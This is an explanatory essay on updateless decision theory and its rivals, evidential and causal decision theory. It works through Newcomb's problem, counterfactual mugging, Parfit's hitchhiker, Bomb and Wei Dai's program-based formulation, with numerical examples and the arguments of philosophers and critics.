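# Updateless decision theory and evidential reasoning about one's own policy

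## What do evidential and causal decision theory tell an agent to maximise?

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 as a contribution to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent that follows UDT identifies the complete plan for responding to observations that had the best prospects before it observed anything, then follows that plan whatever it has learned since. The two dominant older theories in the field are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). All three use expected utility, but they differ in which probabilities should go into it.

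Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and she values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6. She should study, even though fun makes her better off whether she passes or fails, because studying makes her much more likely to pass.

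The 90% and the 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of S given A, written P(S | A), is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. These are clearly the right numbers for the student to use. Philosophers dispute whether conditional probabilities are the right numbers for some other decisions, because P(S | A) measures how good a sign A is of S, and A can be an excellent sign of S without causing S.

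### Conditioning and intervening

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes this point with a coin of unknown bias. In a numerical version, suppose a bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it twice. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before observing anything. Here the prior gives the two-headed coin a probability of 1/2 and heads on the second toss a probability of 3/4. The first toss lands heads. Bayesian updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what one has observed, so the probability of the two-headed coin rises to 2/3 and the probability of heads on the second toss rises to 5/6. The second probability rises because the first toss is evidence about which coin was drawn, even though it has no effect on how the second toss lands.

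If somebody sets the coin down heads up instead of making the first toss, the head showing is no evidence of which coin it is, because both coins have a head. The probability of heads on the next toss therefore stays at 3/4.

In the first case the agent conditions on heads, while in the second somebody intervenes to bring heads about. The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised this difference with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the coin's graph, one arrow runs from the type of coin to the first result and another to the second result. When the agent conditions on the first result, it can reason back along one arrow to the type of coin and then forward along the other to the second result. An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(heads), sets the variable directly and deletes every arrow that leads into it. The agent then recomputes only what is downstream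 of that variable.

An agent can treat its own action in either of these ways, and that gives the two theories. Write u for utility and E for expectation:

- **EDT:** choose the action a with the highest E[u | I do a].
- **CDT:** choose the action a with the highest E[u | do(a)].

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the two calculations differ only in how they weight the possible states of the world. Let s be a state that the agent cannot see and that its action does not affect. An agent following EDT weights each possible s by P(s | a), its probability given the action a, whereas an agent following CDT weights it by P(s).

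*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives an example that shows why somebody might want the causal reading. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 with the world otherwise as it is, she would just have less money than if she took the $100. Robert Stalnaker defended the causal reading in a 1972 letter, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He argued that deliberation compares what will happen if I act with what would happen if I did something else. When an act is merely a sign of something good, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform it.

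EDT also cannot evaluate an action that the agent is certain it will not take. E[u | I do a] is undefined for such an action because calculating it requires dividing by the action's probability, which is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares drop these actions from the comparison, while Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability. CDT does not need a probability for the action.

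One advantage of EDT is that it doesn't need the concept of a cause. Philosophers understand probabilistic dependence well but have never agreed on what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. Leaving causation out makes no difference in most everyday decisions, because an act is usually a sign of exactly those things it causes, as it is for the student.

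### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the two rules recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She can no longer change the contents, and the agent knows all of this.

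| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For an agent following EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 0.99. If utility equals dollars, the expected utility of one-boxing is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000. Given two-boxing, the probability of a full box is 0.01, and the expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, which is lower, so the agent takes one box.

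An agent following CDT treats its act as an intervention. That cuts the arrow from the agent's character, which the predictor studied, to the act, so the act no longer carries any information about the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The agent can two-box and still think p is low. Stalnaker, who favoured two-boxing, added that someone who has just two-boxed should bet on not getting the million.

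With these payoffs, an agent following EDT takes one box if the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Everitt and colleagues conclude that problems with this structure are fairly common, since employers guess whether their staff are trustworthy and spouses guess whether their partners are faithful, and both do somewhat better than chance.

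The case for one-boxing is that agents who do it end up with more money, which by stipulation is all that anybody in the story wants. Agents who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, and agents who take both leave with $11,000. It is hard to see what could recommend a way of choosing that reliably leaves people with so much less.

Two-boxers reply that the comparison is unfair. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, yet buying a business-class ticket would not make anyone rich. Most one-boxers had a full box in front of them, so they were choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and they picked the smaller sum. The book also retells an argument from Nozick. Imagine a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would leave you better off. Whether the opaque box is empty or full,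 she signals that you should take both. You know her advice before she gives it, so you may as well follow it even if she doesn't exist. An agent following EDT rejects advice that it knows a fully informed friend would give.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour one-boxing, deny that the problem penalises rational agents. The predictor pays according to the act she foresees, however the agent arrives at it, so anyone can collect the larger prize by predictably taking one box. A causal decision theorist can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a view on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, although two-boxing remains the rational act afterwards.

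The friend compares two acts while the contents of the box stay fixed, whereas the argument from money compares two kinds of agent, each with the contents that its kind tends to get. Anyone who accepts one of these comparisons as the relevant one has already accepted its verdict, which may be why the dispute has lasted more than fifty years. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

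### Act or policy, prior or update

A disposition to one-box is a simple case of a policy, which is a function that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. If the agent in the coin example sees the first toss and then either bets on the second or declines, there are two possible observations and two actions, so there are four policies, such as "bet after heads, decline after tails".

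Once policies are available, a decision theory has to settle three separate questions: whether the agent evaluates single acts or whole policies, whether it uses its prior or the probabilities it holds after updating on what it has seen, and whether it conditions on the option or intervenes to set it. In their usual forms, EDT and CDT both have the agent evaluate acts and update. After observing o, an EDT agent chooses the act a that maximises E[u | I do a, o], while a CDT agent maximises E[u | do(a), o].

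These matters are easy to confuse in Newcomb's problem, because the agent observes nothing about the opaque box before choosing, so its prior and updated probabilities are the same. Everitt and colleagues separate them by letting the agent look inside first. Suppose it sees the million. The probability of a full box is now 1 whichever act it conditions on, so an agent following EDT takes both boxes, as an agent following CDT does. An EDT agent that foresees this would rather not look, and would even pay to avoid it. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless she receives £100,000, and EDT favours paying. On the dollar figures above, an agent that pays $100,000 and then takes one box expects $890,000, against $11,000 if it sees the contents and takes both. The agent conditions on its act throughout, so the update is what leads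 it to take both boxes.

An agent can also one-box without conditioning. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) considers an agent that reasons causally about its policy, using its prior. Intervening on the act would come too late to change the prediction. But intervening on the policy changes what the predictor bases its prediction on, and so changes the contents of the box, which is why this agent takes one box.

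Evaluating policies also doesn't help much if the agent keeps updating on its observations. The agent that has looked and seen the million, for example, now gives the full box a probability of 1 under every policy, so the only part of a policy that still affects its winnings is the instruction for what to do on seeing a full box. It therefore takes both boxes, as it would if it compared acts. MacDermott and colleagues, who consider only problems with a single decision, find it hard to construct any reasonable case where choosing a policy after updating differs from choosing an act after updating. They argue that an agent has to evaluate policies and also stop conditioning on its observations to act as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting. Their paper sorts six decision theories into a table along these lines.

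An agent following UDT evaluates policies, and it does so by its prior. It is still open whether the agent should choose the policy with the highest expected utility conditional on its having that policy, or the policy that does best when it intervenes on which policy it has. Conditioning requires less knowledge. As MacDermott and colleagues note, one can estimate the probabilities that EDT needs by watching how similar agents fare, whereas estimating those that CDT needs takes an experiment that assigns choices at random, in a way no predictor could have foreseen. Cases such as the smoking lesion count against conditioning, since an agent following EDT gives up a harmless pleasure because the pleasure is a symptom of disease. But those cases concern acts, and mostly agents that update, so it is unclear from them whether conditioning is enough once an agent judges whole policies by its prior,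 or whether it still needs some notion of intervention.

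## Why choose a policy instead of an act?

An agent that judges whole policies by its prior will sometimes do something that it knows will leave it worse off. In the standard examples used to argue for choosing this way, somebody treats the agent well if they predict that it would respond in a particular way to a certain observation. The agent then makes that observation, and responding that way costs it money.

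### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines an agent visited by Omega, a stock character in this literature who is always honest and predicts people's choices extremely well. Omega says it has just tossed a fair coin. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on the agent's answer, and Omega will never come back.

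The agent only has to act on one observation, a request for $100 after tails, so it has two policies to compare. The agent assigns each side of the coin a prior probability of 1/2. If utility equals dollars and Omega predicts correctly, the policy of paying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected utility of 0. Once the agent has seen tails, however, paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0.

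Agents that update therefore refuse to pay, while an agent following UDT pays. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists both EDT and CDT among the theories that refuse. Even an agent following EDT refuses because Omega has told it how the coin landed, so its choice is no longer evidence about anything that matters to it.

If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay Omega. After tails it would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so even an agent following CDT would pay. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and would land tails in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe, so the agent can't take comfort in a copy in another branch collecting $10,000.

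One commenter on Nesov's post asks us to imagine that Omega tells us it would have given us $10,000, but it predicted we would refuse to pay on tails. We would then wish we had been the sort of person who pays, and the commenter argues that being that sort of person means paying when asked. Another commenter objects that the coin has already landed, so heads and tails are no longer equally likely, and that paying now won't help us get the $10,000. Philosophers who write about these cases mostly develop one of these two arguments.

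### Transparent boxes and a ride out of the desert

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before it chooses, so agents following EDT and CDT take both. The best policy depends on which hypothetical situation the predictor considers, a detail that many statements of the problem leave out.

In Abram Demski's essay *Coherent Care*, Omega always fills the small box, and it fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box behind if it saw that the large box was full. Demski notes that Omega could instead consider what the agent would do if it saw that the large box was empty, or consider both situations. The table gives the expected winnings of all four policies, using the amounts from Newcomb's problem and a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

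| Policy | Omega predicts the response to a full box | Omega predicts the response to an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the large box, whatever it holds | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only the large box if it is full, both if it is empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take both if the large box is full, only the large box if it is empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take both, whatever the large box holds | $11,000 | $11,000 |

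If Omega predicts how the agent responds to a full box, the best policy is to take only the large box when it contains the million, leaving $1,000 behind. If an agent with this policy sees an empty box, Omega has made a mistake, and the agent should take both boxes because the prediction did not depend on how it responds to an empty one. If Omega predicts the response to an empty box, the best policy is to take only the large box when it is empty and leave the $1,000, which is much harder to accept. Demski states the full-box version but then discusses an agent that leaves the small box when the large one is empty, which only makes sense if Omega's prediction covers that response.

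In an older version, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, points out that this causes trouble when the agent's choice depends on what it sees. An agent that takes both boxes if the large one is full, and only the large one if it is empty, will falsify any prediction, so Meacham excludes such agents from the game. If the agent does the reverse, any prediction will come true. Meacham assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty, so this policy earns only $1,000, compared with $990,010 when Omega predicts how the agent would respond to a full box. The policy of always taking just the large box does well in every version.

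Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure without the boxes. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes someone dying of thirst in a desert, with no money on him, when a near-perfect predictor drives up. The driver will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when he gets there, and she has no way to make him pay. Suppose he values his life at $1,000,000 and she is right 99% of the time. The policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, while the policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. But once he is at the cash machine, paying only costs him $1,000.

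Agents following EDT and CDT refuse to pay at that point, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as a case where agents following their functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, do better than both. Most people would probably pay out of gratitude or honesty, so the example is relevant to the choice between acts and policies only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing except his life and his money.

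### The argument from the prior

These cases suggest a general argument for choosing policies. It has four premises:

- **Rules yield policies.** A rule for choosing acts, applied to every observation that the agent might make, produces some policy.
- **Payoffs can depend on the whole policy.** What an agent receives can depend on what it would do after observations that it never makes.
- **The prior is the standard.** One policy is better than another if it has the higher expected utility by the agent's prior.
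- **Acts inherit their standing from policies.** An agent should perform the act that the best policy assigns to its situation.

Any rule for choosing act by act yields a policy that is itself one of the available policies. The policy with the highest expected utility under the prior therefore does at least as well, by that measure, as any act-by-act rule. In counterfactual mugging, its expected payoff under the prior is $4,950 higher than that of a rule that refuses to pay.

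Most of the time it does no better at all. Suppose that the probability of each observation o is the same under every policy, and that what happens after o depends only on π(o), the action that the policy assigns to o. Then

V(π) = Σ P(o) × E[u | o, π(o)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations. Each term contains only one of the agent's responses, so the agent can maximise each term separately. That is exactly what an agent does when it updates on o and picks the best act. If somebody offers a bet on the second toss of a coin after showing the first, the best policy and the best act after updating agree.

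This can break down in two ways. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on the response to tails, so an agent that updates on tails drops a term that its response affects. In transparent Newcomb, the policy changes how likely the agent is to see a full box. The breakdown can also occur when nobody is rewarding a disposition. Meacham retells a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

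An agent following EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because that bet wins her $2 rather than $1 if she hears that she will win, and loses her $1 rather than $2 if she hears that she will lose. Over ten bets, she can expect to win once and lose nine times, which leaves her $7 down. If she instead had a policy of betting on the Yankees whatever the predictor told her, she could expect to finish $7 up, because she would hear that she will win nine times out of ten. An agent following CDT also bets on the Yankees, since the announcement has no effect on the game.

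CDT fails in a case called Satan's Apple, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. A single piece never changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so if she treats each choice as independent of the others, she accepts every piece under both CDT and EDT. The whole apple is worth 1, so she finishes at −9, whereas she would have finished at 0 if she had declined every piece.

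Satan's Apple also shows that the argument needs a qualification, because Eve has no best policy. Whatever finite number of pieces she plans to take, one more would be slightly better. In such cases, Meacham lets an agent choose anything close enough to the upper limit. The problem doesn't arise when the number of policies is finite. The claim that rules yield policies also requires that the rule selects an act in every situation, or at least that there is some way of breaking ties. Neither side of the dispute emphasizes either point.

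### Earlier philosophers of commitment

Well before anyone proposed UDT, philosophers had argued that an act can be rational because it follows from a good plan or disposition. David Gauthier defended "constrained maximisation", the disposition to keep agreements with people who can be expected to keep them too, even when breaking one would benefit the agent more. People with this disposition get offers of cooperation that others don't, and Gauthier concluded that acting on it is rational. Edward McClennen argued for "resolute choice", in which an agent follows through on a plan even at a step where it would now prefer to do something else.

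But an agent that first hears of Omega's game after the toss has no plan to be resolute about. Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" covers this case, because he has the agent do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever thought about the matter. He scores a strategy s by

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic gives the agent's initial probabilities and iu its initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder. If one reads ic(w : s) as the probability of w conditional on the agent's following s, the theory is evidential, and a causal reading gives a causal version. The theory doesn't require willpower or foresight, and this, as Meacham says, is where it differs from Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals.

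Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne instead blame the bad result in Satan's Apple on Eve's inability to bind herself in advance, and not on her theory of choice. If she could bind herself, standard decision theory would have her bind herself to a finite number of pieces. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. A theory's good advice in that problem doesn't justify its advice in the original one. He accepts that if no rule could avoid the bad result without binding, the result wouldn't count against any particular rule. But cohesive decision theory avoids it without binding.

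### Why pay once you know?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his example, we can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably and would probably have left us alone if we were the kind of person who refuses to pay. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the blackmail has already happened. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", he writes. He admits that this won't persuade anyone who disagrees, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

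Schwarz answers the claim that policy-choosers end up richer with the two-boxers' reply from Newcomb's problem. Among people who see the same thing in the large box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. Policy-choosers end up richer only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets to see the million. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent would want to count that. He accepts, then, that payoffs can depend on policies and that it can be sensible to compare dispositions by how well they do over a lifetime. But he denies that an act is rational just because it follows from the best disposition.

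Schwarz also doubts that an engineer would need a new decision theory, since she could give the agent different desires instead. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in will refuse blackmail even if he follows CDT, and potential blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. This works well for blackmail and for many cases of cooperation. Schwarz concedes that his agent would still take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, but he thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

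*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) states the objection as a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. An agent that pays Omega $100 after tails violates this principle, and so does a hitchhiker who pays at the cash machine. Anyone who accepts the principle has to deny either that policies should be judged by the prior or that an agent should perform the act the best policy prescribes.

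MacAskill's example, Bomb, makes the consequences of disagreeing more serious. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, and the agent can see the bomb. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left-hand box.

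Under the prior, the policy of taking the left-hand box almost certainly saves $100, with a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of burning to death. It has the higher expected utility unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. But this assumes that the predictor simulated an agent looking at a bomb, and a comment on MacAskill's essay points out that the story doesn't specify this. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the best policy is to go left when the box is empty and right when it holds a bomb, which avoids burning altogether. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* restates the case so that the prediction does concern an agent that sees the bomb, which makes the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs real.

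Demski accepts the unpleasant verdict. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he compares the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and now complains that it was a bad bet. The comparison is only partly fair, because the gambler has already lost his stake, whereas the agent can still take the other box. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but can still leave without paying. He would certainly be better off leaving, but nobody who foresaw that he would do so would have taken his bet.

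MacAskill also argues that a prior is a poor standard for any choice once the agent has better information. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that I prefer hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by my prior, but obviously I should choose hummus. As Demski replies in the comments, this confuses an act with a policy. I could also adopt the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like", which by my prior beats always choosing avocado. In ordinary cases like this one, each payoff depends only on how I respond to what I have learned, so the best policy and updating agree.

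That reply deals with the sandwich but doesn't explain why the prior should still count in counterfactual mugging, where the two disagree. Meacham considers the same complaint against his own theory and thinks it is hard to state without begging the question. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities, the complaint assumes that standard decision theory is right. If it means following cohesive decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable. In his view, a rule is justified by giving the intuitively right verdicts. Both sides then face an awkward case, Bomb for his and Satan's Apple for the other.

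The prior doesn't matter in a modified version of Nesov's story. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing. Paying is therefore the better policy whatever the probability of heads, and the complaint about outdated priors doesn't apply. An agent following CDT still refuses, because once the coin has landed, paying doesn't affect what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. An agent following EDT may well pay even after updating, since paying on heads is good evidence that it would have paid on tails. So this variant gives a reason to care about policies, but a weaker reason to stop updating.

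MacAskill and Schwarz both add that which theory does best depends on the world. In a world that burns followers of FDT at the stake, for example, parents would hope their child followed another theory. Defenders regard such worlds as unfair tests. A commenter on *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) observes that one can imagine a world that punishes the followers of any given decision theory. The argument from the prior doesn't cover these worlds, because it assumes that payoffs depend only on what agents would do. A persecutor who cares which theory agents follow would treat two agents with the same policy differently if they followed different theories.

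### Are acts and policies separate questions?

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory may not be a rival to CDT and EDT. MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. The standard for success at chess is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do badly, and should follow rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure for an agent to run, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts.

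MacAskill himself proposes applying CDT to everything we might want to evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this "global" version of CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He takes a similar view of blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

Demski attributes a similar view to Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations with him. On this view, UDT applies EDT's standard to policies, and its answers differ from EDT's because it answers a different question. Demski finds much the same idea in Cole Wyeth's separation of action theory from policy theory. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes using "decision theory" for the study of which choices are rational and "commitment theory" for the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational. It recommends making a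 single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made this commitment will pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer, and can still say that these acts are irrational.

People who hold this compatibilist view can grant that rules yield policies, that payoffs can depend on policies, and that the prior is a good standard for comparing them. They deny only that the best policy settles which act is rational. But not every version of the view uses the prior. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* points out that global CDT fails in counterfactual mugging if the agent had no occasion to choose its disposition before the toss. Once the agent learns that the coin landed tails, global CDT evaluates dispositions with the updated probabilities, by which a disposition to pay only loses $100. MacAskill's proposal identifies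 the right kind of person to be in situations one can anticipate. To recommend the disposition to pay in Nesov's case, a compatibilist also has to judge dispositions by the prior.

When Omega asks for the money, the agent must either pay or refuse. A compatibilist can say that refusing is rational as an act and paying is rational as a policy, but the agent still has to decide which sense of "rational" to act on.

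### Demski's reply

*Coherent Care* is Demski's attempt to persuade friends who don't see the appeal of UDT, and much of it concerns what a decision problem is. He calls an agent's beliefs, values and available actions at a given moment a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function that assigns an action to every decision-point. Critics of UDT usually present a decision-point, such as an agent looking at a bomb, and ask what the agent should do. Demski instead defines a decision problem as a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a decision procedure and returns what happens and how good the result is. This function may run the procedure at several decision-points, but it can't inspect the procedure's source code.

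Counterfactual mugging fits this definition. Omega tosses a coin and, whichever way it lands, consults the agent's procedure at the decision-point "tails, and Omega wants $100". If the procedure pays, the agent loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads, for an average of $4,950. A procedure that refuses averages $0. The definition excludes problems that punish an agent merely for following UDT, because a problem has access only to the procedure's answers.

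The definition also makes it possible to check whether an agent's beliefs about a problem are accurate. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the agent's probabilities match what happens when that procedure is in place. The smoking lesion problem is not calibrated for CDT. In it, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smoking is a sign of cancer. An agent following CDT smokes anyway. But if everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and smoking no longer indicates who has the lesion. The agent either has false beliefs about the statistics or is wrong to apply them to itself. Demski thinks it is unfair to judge a theory by a problem in which its followers are misinformed.

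Demski argues that Transparent Newcomb is sound, although it seems to have a similar defect in that some agents will never see what the story says they see. His reason is that any agent can be put into the problem mechanically. Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, fills the box or leaves it empty depending on the answer, and shows it to the agent. Demski's preferred test, observation-calibration, requires the agent's probabilities to equal the true probabilities given its observation. Under this test, Omega may consult the agent about an observation that never occurs. A stricter test would count those consultations among the agent's experiences, so an agent that seems to see a full box would have to allow that it might exist only in Omega's imagination. The stricter test favours theories that update. Demski prefers observation-calibration because it appears to cover more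 problems, though he says he could come to think the two tests cover the same ones.

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it. Bomb does this with its story of the long-dead predictor, which puts an agent that would take the left-hand box in front of a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times, and Demski would weight that outcome by that probability. The philosopher David Lewis had resisted this sort of requirement because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational and may not know themselves well. Demski attributes the disagreement to different aims, since an adviser has to work with people's flaws and a designer has no reason to build them in.

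The definition makes the prior a natural standard, but not a mandatory one. Demski says that UDT is optimal if one accepts observation-calibration and judges procedures by their average performance over a whole problem. Schwarz doesn't accept that average as the standard for what someone should do now. He can accept the full account of how the agent reached its current situation and still object that the average includes money the agent can no longer get.

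Demski's argument against compatibilism is meant to close this gap. He says an agent is a collection of parts and decisions that share a purpose, much as an animal's heart and teeth all serve its survival. Good advice about one decision shouldn't undermine the others. If policy theory recommends paying and act theory recommends refusing, act theory is recommending that the agent work against itself. This supports the premise that an act's justification comes from the policy it belongs to.

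How much it supports depends on what counts as working against oneself. Demski suggests that decision-points are in conflict when some other procedure would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. By this standard, Eve's choices in Satan's Apple are in conflict, since at every piece she would prefer a plan of stopping somewhere to being expelled from Eden. Refusing to pay also involves a conflict in the symmetrical version of counterfactual mugging, where a policy of always paying gains the agent $9,900 however the coin lands. Refusing in Nesov's original does not, because the agent that sees tails would lose $100 by paying, even though the agent that sees heads would like it to pay.

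Demski allows that an agent might refuse Omega. He suggests that an agent could be uncertain about what it ought to care about, and could treat how the coin really landed as part of that question. Such an agent wants money in the real world and doesn't care what happens in the world where the coin landed heads. It refuses Omega, but its decision-points would still share a purpose. Demski says this picture is unfinished, but as it stands, it implies that the ban on infighting leads to full UDT only for agents that care about the heads world and the tails world alike.

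He also concedes that although each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal UDT procedure, no single UDT procedure is optimal for all of them, because the problems don't specify a prior and the agent has to supply one. EDT and CDT need only the agent's beliefs and desires at the time of the decision.

The comments on Nesov's post describe No-mega, which is as honest and as good at predicting as Omega but gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega and nothing to people who would pay. If the agent's prior gives probability p to a visit from No-mega and 1 − p to a visit from Omega, the expected value is $4,950 × (1 − p) for the policy of paying Omega and $10,000 × p for the policy of refusing. Refusing is better if p is above about 33%. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega has introduced itself, but an updateless agent still has to take No-mega into account, and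 should keep its $100 if its prior made the two visitors equally likely.

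## How does updateless decision theory compute a choice, and would it keep its own rule?

To weigh Omega against No-mega, an agent has to work out what would follow from paying and from refusing, including in situations other than its own. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) sets out a procedure for this. The agent is a computer program, S, that can read its own source code. Its input, X, is a string of bits recording all its memories and sensory data, and its output, Y, is a string that represents its decision. Telling S to find Y by running S would be circular, because Dai's question is how S should choose Y.

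### An agent that reasons about its own output

Dai begins with the difference it would make if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y, and someone who can read that program can trace what happens next. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. Y can also affect a program that never calls S, if the program contains a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S and so also returns Y. Dai calls effects of this more general kind logical consequences.

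He then treats the physical universe as a "world-program" that runs S in one or more places, so preferences about the universe become preferences about how the world-program runs. In his code for counterfactual mugging, the world-program calls S if the coin lands on the side where Omega asks for money, and calls Omega's model of S if it lands on the other. The agent only has to estimate how much likelier the model is to return "give $100" if S does, not whether it causes Omega's prediction.

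The agent may not know which program it lives in, so Dai gives S a list of programs that it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A complete run of P1 is an execution history, E1, and S has a utility function U over lists of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. If what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, U reduces to a utility for each history and a probability for each program, and these probabilities act as the agent's prior.

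When S receives X, it considers each possible output Y in turn. For each one it forms a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories, which represents how the programs would probably run if S returned Y. It then returns the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where the sum runs over all possible lists.

The hard part is finding P_Y. What S returns on X and everything that follows from it are mathematical facts, but no real agent can deduce them all. Dai assumes that S has a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplies the probabilities, but he doesn't explain how it works. He lists as open problems how to handle mathematical uncertainty and how to translate human preferences faithfully into preferences about programs. His use of expected utility is a placeholder until someone solves the first problem.

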